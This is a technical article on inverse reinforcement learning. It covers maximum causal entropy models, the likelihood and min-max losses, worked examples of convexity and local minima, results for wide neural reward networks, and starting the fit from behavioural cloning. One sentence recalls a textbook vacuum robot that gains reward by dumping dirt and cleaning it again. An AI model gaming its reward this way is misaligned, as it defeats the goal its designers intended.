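# Local minima in inverse reinforcement learning with parametric reward models, and initialisation from imitation

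## How a reward is fitted to behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), who surveyed the field, describe IRL as modelling the preferences of another agent, which spares the engineer from specifying a reward by hand.

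Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published three methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended the methods for acquiring a skill from someone who already has it and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also characterised the full set of rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because any behaviour is optimal under it, so an IRL method needs some rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

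Alignment researchers took up the problem because people are bad at writing down what they want. Russell and Norvig's textbook has a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. If a machine could infer goals from human behaviour, nobody would have to write the faulty rule. The forum post *IRL in General Environments* describes the eventual aim of IRL as understanding human goals, but criticises typical algorithms for assuming a small, tidy environment and not specifying how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions. A second proposal applies the method to AI systems themselves, inferring a system's goal from its behaviour. Both proposals need the fitted reward to be correct, not just good enough to imitate the demonstrator.

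### The environment and the records

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function r(s, a). The process starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution and runs for T steps, where T is the horizon. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on earlier states or actions. Many definitions add a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but a finite horizon makes it optional, and leaving it out keeps the formulas short.

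For a bicycle courier, the states are the junctions of a city and the actions are the streets that lead out of each one. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy in the MDP produces a trajectory, the sequence s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on to step T. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the agent whose reward is unknown, such as the log of one of the courier's deliveries. In IRL, the analyst has a set of demonstrations and knows, or can at least simulate, everything in the MDP except the reward r.

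Behavioural cloning (BC) requires less computation than IRL. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, without a reward or access to the environment. BC may be the better choice if the only goal is imitation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) compare the two methods in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, setting computation aside. In their account, IRL is preferable when a low-dimensional reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour but the policy is difficult to write down directly. BC is preferable when a simple class of policies contains the demonstrator's policy but no available reward produces it. The courier is an example of the first case, since they may care about little more than distance and hills, but a full table of their turns, with one for every junction and destination, would be enormous. A reward can also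 be reused when the environment changes. If a bridge closes, the analyst can plan new routes with the same reward, whereas the cloned policy does not adapt.

### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

If the analyst assumes that the courier always takes the best route, one odd turn in the records can rule out every reward except trivial ones. Analysts therefore usually assume that the demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is β times the entropy of the policy, where entropy is the average of −log π(a | s) over the actions taken, summed over the steps of the trajectory. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and largest for one that picks evenly among its actions. The positive number β sets how much reward each unit of entropy is worth.

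For any reward exactly one policy maximises this combined score from every state, and it is called the soft-optimal policy. Three equations define it when the set of actions is finite:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / β )

π(a | s) = exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β )

The soft Q-function, Q, is the value of taking action a now and behaving soft-optimally afterwards. The soft value, V, is the value of being in state s. V is zero after the last step, T, so Q at step T is just the reward. That gives V at step T, which gives Q at step T − 1, and so on back to the start. This backward computation is called soft value iteration. Strictly, Q, V and π also carry a time index, because a turn that is good with two steps left may be bad with twenty left.

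Only the middle equation differs from ordinary planning, which uses the maximum over actions where this equation uses a smooth approximation. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0 and β is 1, the soft value is log(e + 1), about 1.31, and the policy takes the better action 73 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it takes the better action more than 99.99 per cent of the time. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes the model demonstrator as acting close to randomly when the actions differ little in expected total reward, and nearly always picking the best one when it is much better. As *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out, V is both the constant that makes the action probabilities add up to one and the value of the state, including the expected entropy from that state onward.

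Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed this model of the demonstrator in 2010 and called the resulting method maximum causal entropy IRL. It replaced Ziebart's maximum entropy IRL of 2008, which measured the entropy of whole trajectories. In a random environment, that entropy includes randomness the agent can't control, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the older method could therefore learn policies that head for the most unpredictable parts of the state space. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the action choices, each conditional on what the agent knows at that moment.

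Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the fault with an example adapted from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal by a long, certain path or try a shortcut that may leave it in a bad state. Applied to this setting, the 2008 formula weights each trajectory by its transition probabilities and by a term that grows with its return. If the reward at the goal is large enough, trajectories in which the shortcut succeeds get most of the probability, as if the agent could control the random transitions.

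Ziebart's derivation began with features rather than a noisy demonstrator. Features are measured properties φ(s, a) of each step, such as metres ridden or metres climbed. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, any policy whose expected feature totals equal the demonstrator's earns the same expected return, whatever the weights. Many policies can meet that condition, so Ziebart chose the one with the highest causal entropy. This is the soft-optimal policy for a reward that is linear in the features. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers, the penalties that enforce the matching.

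### Two losses

A parametric reward model r(s, a; θ) computes the reward from adjustable numbers θ, which may be feature weights or the weights of a neural network. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the move from linear rewards to deep networks and credits the networks with making the approach scale to complex problems. Fitting θ requires a loss, a number that is low when the reward explains the demonstrations well. Two losses are in common use.

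The likelihood loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions under the soft-optimal policy of the current reward, averaged over demonstrations:

likelihood loss = − average over demonstrations of Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

A reward is good under this loss if its soft-optimal policy would often have chosen the demonstrator's actions. The loss is still in use; *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from it to score the actions of payment fraudsters.

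The min-max loss compares returns instead of probabilities:

min-max loss = best soft return under r − average return of the demonstrations under r

"Soft return" means expected return plus the entropy bonus, so the first term is the score of the soft-optimal policy. The name comes from the two optimisations involved, maximising over policies to compute the first term and minimising the resulting loss over θ. A large loss means that some policy does much better than the demonstrator under the current reward, so the reward poorly explains what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. When the reward is linear in features and β equals 1, this loss is exactly the function that remains to be minimised in Ziebart's matching problem.

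If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the min-max loss is β times the likelihood loss. The equations for the soft-optimal policy give β log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), where Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward plus the expected V of the next state. With deterministic dynamics, that expected value is V(sₜ₊₁). In the sum over a demonstration, it cancels against the −V(sₜ₊₁) from the following step, leaving the sum of the rewards minus V(s₁). Negating this and averaging over the demonstrations shows that β times the likelihood loss equals V(s₁) minus the average return of the demonstrations, which is the min-max loss.

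When transitions are random, the cancellation leaves a remainder equal to the difference between the value of the next state and its expected value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these remainders average to zero over the demonstrator's true distribution of trajectories, so with unlimited data the two losses agree, up to the factor β, for any dynamics. On a finite set of demonstrations, they agree only when the dynamics are deterministic. They also show that, with unlimited data, minimising either loss brings the policy's distribution of trajectories as close to the demonstrator's as the reward model allows, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts draws from another.

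### The gradient

To lower the loss one needs to know which way to move θ. Write ∇r(s, a; θ) for the reward gradient, the list of numbers that tells how fast the reward of action a in state s rises with each parameter. Then the direction to move in is

E over demonstrations [ Σₜ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ] − E over the current policy [ Σₜ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

which is the demonstrator's expected sum of reward gradients minus the current policy's. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its loss gradient from the same two terms for an arbitrary parametric reward. When the reward is linear in features, ∇r is just the feature vector, and the expression becomes a difference in feature totals. When every state has a parameter of its own, it becomes a difference in visitation frequencies, meaning how often the demonstrations and the policy each pass through the state.

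This gradient is exact for the min-max loss, even though changing θ also changes the soft-optimal policy and the formula has no term for that change. The policy already maximises its own score, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on that score, and only the direct effect of θ on the rewards remains. For the likelihood loss, the gradient is exact up to the scale 1/β under deterministic dynamics, because the two losses then coincide. Gleave and Toyer derive the formula from the likelihood and note that one step requires the recorded transitions to follow the true transition probabilities. A finite sample may not do so, but they regard the step as a reasonable approximation for a large enough dataset.

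With a small dataset, the min-max loss can fit a reward to chance outcomes. Suppose a demonstrator has only one action, which leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and the red room comes up in seven of ten recorded draws. The red room has reward θ and the blue room has reward zero. The likelihood loss is flat in θ because the only available action has probability one under any reward. That seems right, since someone without a choice reveals no preference. The min-max loss is the policy's expected reward minus the average recorded reward, or 0.5θ − 0.7θ = −0.2θ, which falls without limit as θ grows. The fit therefore favours red rooms only because red came up two more times than expected, and only more data or a bound on θ would stop θ from growing. The exact likelihood gradient avoids this because it doesn't depend on which room came up. At each recorded step, it compares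 the reward gradients the policy would collect on average after the demonstrated action with those it would collect on average from that state.

### One iteration

Gleave and Toyer's algorithm is short. It starts from some initial guess at θ, and then each iteration goes as follows.

1. Solve for the policy. Run soft value iteration backwards from the last step with the current reward.
2. Compare visitation frequencies. Run the policy forwards from the starting states to find how often it reaches each state and takes each action, and count the same things in the demonstrations.
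3. Move the parameters. Take the difference from step 2, weight it by the reward gradients, multiply by a small step size and add the result to θ.

The first step, finding a policy for the current reward, is the inner loop. Repeating all three steps to update the reward is the outer loop. Each small change to the reward parameters θ therefore requires solving a new planning problem, which takes little computation in a small MDP.

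Suppose the river road appears in six of every ten of the courier's deliveries, but the policy for the current reward uses it in only three of ten. If the river road has its own parameter, the gradient for that parameter is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and a step size of 0.5 raises the road's reward by 0.15. In the next inner loop, the backward sweep passes this increase on to the junctions that lead to the river, so the policy chooses the river road more often, even from several streets away. This narrows the gap, which makes the next step smaller. When the policy visits everything as often as the courier does, the gradient is zero and the parameters stop changing.

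A neural network goes through the same cycle, but its parameters are shared across streets, so a step that raises the reward of the river road also shifts the reward of other streets, including streets that no courier in the records took. Gleave and Toyer note that the original justification from maximum entropy and matched features no longer applies when the reward is non-linear, although the method "does still appear to work well in practice".

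### One state, two actions

The smallest useful example has one state, one step and two actions, Left and Right. The reward is θ for Right and 0 for Left, and β is 1. The demonstrator picks Right 8 times in 10.

With a single step there is nothing to plan, so Q is the reward itself. The soft value is log(1 + exp(θ)), and the soft-optimal policy picks Right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

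The reward gradient is 1 for Right and 0 for Left. Its average over the demonstrations is therefore 0.8, its average over the policy is p, and the direction to move in is 0.8 − p. Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 1, the fit goes like this:

| Iteration | θ | Probability of Right | 0.8 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.574 | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.628 | 0.172 |
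| 3 | 0.697 | 0.668 | 0.132 |
| Limit | 1.386 | 0.800 | 0 |

The fitting ends where p is 0.8, so exp(θ) = 0.8/0.2 and θ = log 4, about 1.39. The likelihood loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), and the min-max loss is log(1 + exp(θ)) − 0.8θ. Both are 0.693 at the start and 0.500 at the end, as expected with deterministic dynamics. The slope of the loss changes at the rate p(1 − p), which is positive for every θ, so the curve bends upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. With a sensible step size, the fitting reaches that point from any starting value.

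The value 1.39 is a difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to both would leave the policy unchanged. It is also in units of β, so assuming β = 2 would have given 2.77 from the same ten choices. If the demonstrator had picked Right all ten times, the gradient would have been 1 − p, which never reaches zero, and θ would have grown without limit. BC would have produced the 0.8 directly by counting, and the logarithm of the cloned odds is the fitted reward. This is the basis for starting IRL from a cloned policy.

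The fit went smoothly because the example had three features that larger problems lack. First, the reward was linear in its one parameter. With a network, the gradient multiplies the mismatch between demonstrator and policy by the network's derivatives. This product can be zero while the mismatch remains, so the weights can stop changing before the policy matches the demonstrator. Second, the policy had a closed formula. In a city with a hundred thousand junctions, the inner loop may return only an approximate policy, which introduces errors into the gradient. Third, the demonstrations covered the only state. Most of the courier's city never appears in the records, and the demonstrator's term in the gradient is zero for those streets, regardless of what the courier would have thought of them.

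## When the loss has local minima and when it does not

The two-action fit reached log 4 from every starting value because its loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the curve. If a distant value of θ has a lower loss than the current one, the line between those two points slopes down towards the better value. The loss lies on or below that line, so even a tiny step towards the better value lowers it. A convex loss therefore has no bad local minima, which are settings that no small change improves even though a distant setting is better.

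Whether an IRL loss is convex depends on the choice of loss, whether the transitions are random, and how the parameters enter the reward. The simplest case is the min-max loss with a linear reward, which is convex.

### A maximum of straight lines

If a policy is held fixed while the reward changes, its visitation frequencies stay the same, so its expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards with those frequencies as weights. Its entropy bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so its soft return is a linear function of the rewards plus a constant. The best soft return is the maximum of these functions over all policies, which is convex. The loss subtracts the demonstrations' average return, which is also linear in the rewards, so the loss is convex too. It is also convex in the parameters θ if the reward is linear in them. The simplest such reward has a free value for every state and action.

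In the two-action fit, a policy that picks Right with probability p and has entropy H(p) contributes the line pθ + H(p) − 0.8θ. For p = 0.5 this is 0.693 − 0.3θ, and for p = 1 it is 0.2θ. For p = 0.8, the demonstrator's rate, the line is flat at 0.500. The loss never falls below this flat line and touches it at θ = log 4.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this argument for arbitrary dynamics. Random transitions change how often each policy visits each state, but every policy still gives a straight line. The argument also puts no condition on the demonstrator, so the loss stays convex under misspecification, when the demonstrator doesn't choose the way the model assumes. They then compare the fitted policy's divergence from the demonstrator with that of the best policy the reward model allows. Convexity helps them prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, whereas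 earlier bounds shrank only as 1/√n.

A convex loss can still have many minimisers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a linear reward's min-max loss has no curvature along a direction exactly when moving the reward in that direction leaves the soft-optimal policy's trajectories unchanged. Potential shaping, which adds a difference between the potentials of successive states, can create such directions. All the rewards along one imitate equally well, but they may lead to different behaviour if the environment changes. Fitting can also be slow, because the curvature may vary sharply between parameter settings. Their bound on this variation grows exponentially with the distance between the settings divided by β, so it allows sharp changes when β is small and the demonstrator is nearly deterministic. Unlike getting stuck in a local minimum, slow progress on a convex loss can be fixed by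 running more iterations.

### Luck in the likelihood loss

The likelihood loss has the same shape only if luck plays no part in the transitions. Otherwise, turning it into the min-max loss leaves a remainder at each step, the gap between the value of the state actually reached and its expected value. Call this remainder the residual:

δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[ V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ ]

With the residuals kept, the sum over one demonstration is

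−β Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = V(s₁) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ δₜ

With a fixed starting state, the first two terms on the right are the demonstration's min-max loss. So β times the likelihood loss, averaged over the demonstrations, equals the min-max loss plus the average total residual.

The residual is positive when the state reached has a higher value, under the current reward, than the average over the states the action could have led to. Both the value and the average are convex in the reward, because V(s) is, as before, a maximum of straight lines, and an average of convex functions is convex. But the residual is the difference between them, and a difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Under deterministic transitions, the state reached is the expected one, so the residual is zero and the likelihood loss is convex. This holds even if the starting state is random, since Schlaginhaufen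 and Kamgarpour show that the likelihood loss then equals a min-max loss whose starting states are the recorded ones.

They give a counterexample for random transitions that is small enough to work by hand. It has two states (x and y), two actions (a and b), two steps, and β = 1. The process starts in x. Action a always leads to y, while b leads to x or y with equal probability. The first step gives no reward. At the second step, action a gives a reward of θx in state x and θy in state y, and action b gives zero in both.

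The values at the second step are V(x) = log(1 + exp(θx)) and V(y) = log(1 + exp(θy)). At the first step, a is worth V(y) and b is worth ½V(x) + ½V(y), so a is ahead by ½(V(y) − V(x)). The dataset is a single trajectory, (x, b, y, a): the demonstrator gambled on b, landed in y and took a there. Its likelihood loss is

log( 1 + exp( ½(V(y) − V(x)) ) ) + log( 1 + exp(−θy) )

The first term is the negative log-probability of choosing b at the start, and the second is the negative log-probability of choosing a in y. The residual, V(y) minus the expected value of the gamble, equals ½(V(y) − V(x)).

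Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour evaluate the loss at two settings and at their midpoint. Splitting each of the three values into the min-max loss and a residual shows the source of the problem.

| (θx, θy) | V(x) | V(y) | Min-max loss | Residual | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 2.127 | 4.018 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.2919 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.313 | 3.049 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.6431 |
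| (−4, 2) | 0.018 | 2.127 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.4802 |

The min-max loss is lower at the midpoint than at either end, while the likelihood loss is higher. This is because the agent can always choose b in x and earn zero, so V(x) can't fall below zero. Lowering θx from 2 to −1 reduces V(x) by 1.81, but lowering it from −1 to −4 reduces it by only 0.30 more. V(y) falls by a little under 1 each time. The gap between the states therefore widens and then narrows, which makes the gamble least attractive at the midpoint. There, b has a probability of 0.20 under the model, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 at the ends.

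This loss is not even quasiconvex, which is a weaker condition than convexity. A function is quasiconvex if its value between two points never exceeds the larger of the values at those points, so the settings with a loss below any given level form a convex region. Here the settings with a loss below 1.5 include both ends but not the midpoint, so the region is not convex. An increasing rescaling of the loss would not change which values are larger, so it could not make the loss convex.

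### A trap on the line and a plateau in the plane

Three loss values can prove that a ridge separates two low regions along one line, but that isn't enough to show that a fit gets stuck, and this loss has no local minimum in the full plane. Raising θx lowers the loss at every point, because a better x always makes the gamble more attractive. The loss can approach zero if both parameters grow and θx becomes much larger than the other.

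The slope can be very small, though. When θx is far below zero, V(x) is already almost zero, so changing θx has almost no effect. Adjusting θy alone can reduce the loss only to log 4, about 1.386, at θy = log 3. Starting from θx = −4 and θy = log 3, gradient descent with a step size of 1 takes a couple of hundred steps to bring θx up to zero. From θx = −10, it takes about 66,000. An analyst who saw the loss stay at about 1.386 for 10,000 iterations might mistake this plateau for a local minimum.

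If the fit is restricted to the line through the two ends, the trap becomes a true local minimum. The reward then has a single parameter u, with θx = −1 + 3u and θy = 3 + u, which makes it an ordinary linear reward model with a fixed baseline and one weight. Descent from u = −1, the point (−4, 2), stops at about u = −1.9, or (−6.7, 1.1), with a loss of about 1.386. Every start at or to the left of the midpoint ends in the same place, while starts a little further to the right approach a loss of zero. A linear reward therefore does not prevent local minima when the analyst combines the likelihood loss with random transitions.

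One constructed environment with one demonstration can't show how often this happens in practice. More data weakens the effect. If a share q of the demonstrator's gambles land in y, the average residual is 2q − 1 times its value in the table. A single lucky gamble has q = 1, which gives the full table value. If 55 of 100 gambles land in y, the residual is a tenth of that. With unlimited data it vanishes, leaving the convex min-max loss.

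The drawback of the min-max loss is that it fits the reward to chance outcomes, as with the red and blue rooms. For d parameters and β = 1, the squared parameter error in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bounds, weighted by the curvature of the loss, is about d/n under deterministic dynamics and can be larger under random ones. They expect that a likelihood fit could keep the error at about d/n if the demonstrator matches the model and the minimum can be found. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find it under random transitions, even for environments small enough to list in a table.

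### When the reward is a neural network

In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the linear reward with a neural network and called the method deep maximum entropy IRL. Computing the gradient of the loss still requires only the chain rule. Backpropagation multiplies the mismatch in visitation frequencies at each state and action by the reward gradient there and sums the products.

The loss is still convex in the rewards, but it need not be convex in the weights θ. Its second derivative in θ is the sum of two terms. The first is the curvature in the rewards, multiplied on both sides by the reward gradients, and it is never negative. The second is the sum of each mismatch between the policy and the demonstrator times the second derivative of the corresponding reward. This term is zero for a linear reward, whose second derivatives are zero, but it can have either sign for a network. It is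 also zero when the policy matches the demonstrator everywhere, so the risk of negative curvature is at weights that leave a substantial mismatch.

A local minimum is easy to construct in the two-action example. Suppose that, as one weight grows, the network's reward for Right rises to 0.5, falls back to zero and then rises past 1.39. A fit that starts on the first rise stops at its top, with a loss of 0.574 instead of 0.500. The policy there picks Right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the demonstrator. This mismatch is still large, but the fit stops because the loss gradient is the mismatch multiplied by the reward gradient, which is zero at the top of the rise.

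A non-convex loss doesn't always have poor local minima, however. Let the reward for Right be the product of two weights, w₁w₂, which is a minimal two-layer network. The loss is lowest wherever the product is 1.39, with both weights positive or both negative. The origin lies between these two regions, and there the loss is 0.693 and the gradient is zero. It is a saddle point, because raising both weights together or lowering both together reduces the loss. All the local minima of this non-convex loss are global minima.

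### Guarantees for wide networks

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that, for very wide two-layer networks, every point where training can stop is about as good as the best. The paper acknowledges that the loss is non-convex in the weights and that a zero gradient alone does not guarantee a near-optimal solution.

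The reward network takes a unit vector x that describes the state and action. It has m hidden units, each with its own weights. Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the weighted sum of the entries of x if this is positive and zero otherwise. The network gives each output a fixed random sign, plus or minus with equal probability, then adds up the results and scales down the total. Training changes only the hidden units' weights, which start as random Gaussian values. A second network of the same form approximates the soft Q-function.

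A ReLU is linear in its weights until it switches on or off. In a very wide network, small changes to many units can add up to a useful change in the output, so few units need to switch. The network therefore behaves like a linear model near its random initialisation, with features given by x multiplied by the initial pattern of active units. For a fixed policy, the objective that Zhang and colleagues maximise is concave in the weights up to an error of order 1/√m, where m is the network's width, so a point with zero gradient, together with its soft-optimal policy, is close to a global optimum.

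The proof rests on three formal assumptions:

- Under any policy, the distribution of states approaches its long-run form at a geometric rate, whatever the starting state.
- Differences between two linearised Q-functions bound the differences between their soft values tightly enough to give the Q-learning step a unique target. Zhang and colleagues themselves call this condition strong.
- The vectors x don't pile up near any flat surface through the origin, since small weight changes would otherwise switch many units at once.

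The setting also has finitely many actions and discounts later rewards by a factor γ.

The algorithm avoids a full inner loop by alternating one update of the Q-function with one update of the reward, using different step sizes so that the policy adapts faster than the reward. It needs on the order of ε⁻⁸ steps to reach an error of ε, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a nested version, which needs only about ε⁻⁴ reward updates but runs k + 2 inner steps at iteration k. Its inner steps also total on the order of ε⁻⁸, so the proven bounds don't show that the single loop saves Q-function updates. The network's finite width adds a further error. The slowest-shrinking part of that error falls as m^(−¼), where m is the number of units, so halving it takes sixteen times as many units.

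The accompanying bound on the amount of data can't be a useful guide to how many demonstrations are needed to identify a reward. It requires at least 2 ln(2/δ) / (ε² m² (1 − γ)²) demonstrations to come within ε of the true reward's likelihood with probability 1 − δ. Since the network width m is squared in the denominator, the bound implies that wider networks need fewer demonstrations. With m = 1,000, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives 0.07 of a demonstration. That could make sense if the rewards shrank as the network grew, so that every policy was nearly random and the likelihood hardly varied.

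Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues equate the likelihood of the recorded demonstrations with the min-max objective. By the residual formula, the two agree on a finite dataset only when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, the theorem is best read as a result about the min-max loss. It can't hold for the likelihood loss in general. The one-parameter model above has a local minimum even though its reward is perfectly linear, so making a network behave linearly would not remove the minimum.

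The experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot control, with a single demonstration per task. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with BC and several IRL and imitation methods, including f-IRL, which matches the demonstrator's state visits, and IQ-Learn, which learns a soft Q-function directly. Scores are average returns over three random seeds. Some of the IQ-Learn scores come from that method's original paper because the team could not reproduce them.

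| Task | BC | f-IRL | IQ-Learn | Single-loop IRL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 21 | 2,994 | 3,546 | 3,263 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,650 | 5,043 | 5,075 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,483 | 5,134 | 5,182 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,854 | 4,363 | 4,920 | 5,926 |

The single-loop method scores highest of the four methods on three tasks and reaches 83 to 99.5 per cent of the demonstrator's return. This is good imitation from very little data, but it doesn't test the theorem. The reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units, whereas the proof assumes infinite width. The actions are continuous instead of finite, and soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, replaces the analysed Q-learning step. A high return also doesn't show whether the reward fit reached a global optimum, because many rewards can produce the same running gait.

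### A condition on the outputs

Another approach is to analyse the network's outputs instead of its weights. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. A non-convex loss can satisfy this inequality, and wherever it holds, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

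Kang fits a Q-network from a fixed log of behaviour and recovers the reward afterwards. The first term of the objective is the likelihood of the recorded actions. It determines the differences between the Q-values within a state, but doesn't change when a constant is added to all of them. The second term determines that constant by requiring the Q-value of an anchor action, whose reward the analyst already knows, to equal that reward plus the discounted expected soft value of the next state. An auxiliary network estimates this expected value, so the method needs no model of the transitions.

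If the Q-values at the recorded points could be chosen independently, this objective would satisfy the PL inequality. When a network produces them, the result also depends on how its outputs change with its weights. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀg, and its squared length is gᵀJJᵀg. If every eigenvalue of JJᵀ is at least some positive μ, this is at least μ times the squared length of g. The gradient with respect to the weights is then zero only where g is zero, which the PL inequality guarantees is a global minimum. Kang assumes such a lower bound on the eigenvalues for both the Q-network and the auxiliary network, over a region that contains the whole path of the fit.

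Without the margin, the loss can have a local minimum like the one on the bump. There, the derivative of the single output with respect to the weight was zero, so JJᵀ was zero and the mismatch produced no gradient for the weight.

Kang states that, under these assumptions and with suitable step sizes, the expected excess loss on the recorded data falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps. That is much faster than a bound of order ε⁻⁸, but most of the difference comes from assuming a fixed margin μ throughout. Kang gives the main arguments as proof sketches and warns that the sum of two functions that satisfy the PL inequality need not satisfy it. The proof works here because one term controls the differences within a state and the other controls the constant.

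The same reasoning could in principle apply to a reward network under the min-max loss, but the condition is much harder to meet. The Q-network objective depends on the network's outputs only at a finite set of points from the log. The min-max loss depends on the reward wherever the policy might go, and a soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, so J would need a row for every reachable state and action. If the network has fewer weights than J has rows, JJᵀ has a zero eigenvalue and the condition fails. The condition is also stricter than necessary. A courier reward with two weights, for distance and hills, fails it in a city with thousands of junctions, although its min-max loss is convex.

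### Starting from imitation instead of a random draw

Zhang and colleagues' theorem and Kang's lemma for wide networks both assume random initialisation, so as stated, neither covers a network initialised from a cloned policy. In Zhang and colleagues' proof, random initialisation leaves about half the hidden units active for any given input, which gives the linearised model a rich set of features.

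Zhang and colleagues state their concavity result for any two settings of the weights, but it can hold only for weights near a random draw. Suppose every unit is off for the action Right. The reward for Right and its gradient are then both zero, so the result would imply that almost no improvement is possible in a wide network. But switching on the units with a plus sign raises the reward for Right by a fixed amount, however wide the network is. If the demonstrator chooses Right more often than the policy does, the objective also improves by a fixed amount.

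The effect of starting from imitation depends on how far the imitation training moved the weights. If it began at a random draw and moved them only slightly, the linear approximation still holds, and the analyst can count the imitation phase as the first steps of the fit. The min-max loss is then nearly convex, so every start leads to about the same loss. Imitation could save steps but would not lead to a better optimum. If the training moved the weights far, as it often does in networks of practical size, the guarantee no longer applies. Local minima are then possible, and a good start might make a difference.

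Kang's condition is more useful here because it doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained. Random initialisation is used only in the lemma that verifies the condition for wide networks. An analyst who starts a Q-network from imitation can compute the eigenvalues of JJᵀ at the recorded points and check that the smallest is well above zero. The check has to be repeated during the fit because the smallest eigenvalue can later approach zero. A cloned policy is also a useful starting point for this objective. The likelihood term is the BC loss with the Q-values as scores, so imitation fits the differences between actions' Q-values within each state and leaves mainly a constant for each state to fit.

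### What a convex formulation gives up

The other way to deal with local minima is to choose a formulation that has none, as the first IRL algorithms did. If a policy is known, its expected return is linear in the reward, so the condition that no other action would be better in a given state is a linear inequality. Ng and Russell (2000) collected these inequalities, added a preference for small rewards and for rewards that make the demonstrated actions clearly better than the alternatives, and solved the resulting linear program. The min-max loss with a linear reward also has no local minima, and it allows for a demonstrator who makes mistakes.

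When the loss is convex, two analysts with the same data and features will reach the same minimum loss from different starting points, unless at least one of them stops before the optimisation converges. Penalties that keep the weights small or push many of them to zero are also convex, as are constraints such as requiring that the reward for hills is never positive. The loss is exactly convex only if the inner loop is solved exactly, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment.

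Convexity requires that the average of any two rewards in the class also belong to the class. This fails if the courier minds only hills steeper than some unknown threshold and the analyst wants to fit that threshold. The average of a reward that penalises everything above 5 per cent and one that penalises everything above 10 per cent has a half penalty between 5 and 10 per cent and a full penalty above 10, which no single threshold can produce. The analyst can restore convexity by giving each candidate threshold its own weight, but the model then needs more demonstrations because it has many weights to estimate instead of one threshold.

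The biggest drawback of a linear reward model is that it can't learn features. A deep network can learn from the demonstrations that steepness matters only when the road is wet, but a linear model needs that combination supplied in advance. As a compromise, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest taking the features from a network trained beforehand and using IRL to fit only the weights on top. The loss stays convex as long as the features are fixed during the fit. The guarantee for very wide networks involves a similar trade-off, but with random features instead of trained ones.

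A convex loss can also lead to the wrong reward. In the two-state example, the demonstrator gambled on b and happened to land in y. The likelihood loss always falls when θx rises, because someone who risks ending up in x presumably doesn't mind x. The min-max loss, which is convex, always falls when θx drops, because the demonstrator collected no reward in x. Minimising it also pushes θy up without limit, so from any starting point the fitted policy ends up taking the certain route to y almost every time and almost never chooses b, the only first action on record.

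## Why fitting gets harder in larger environments

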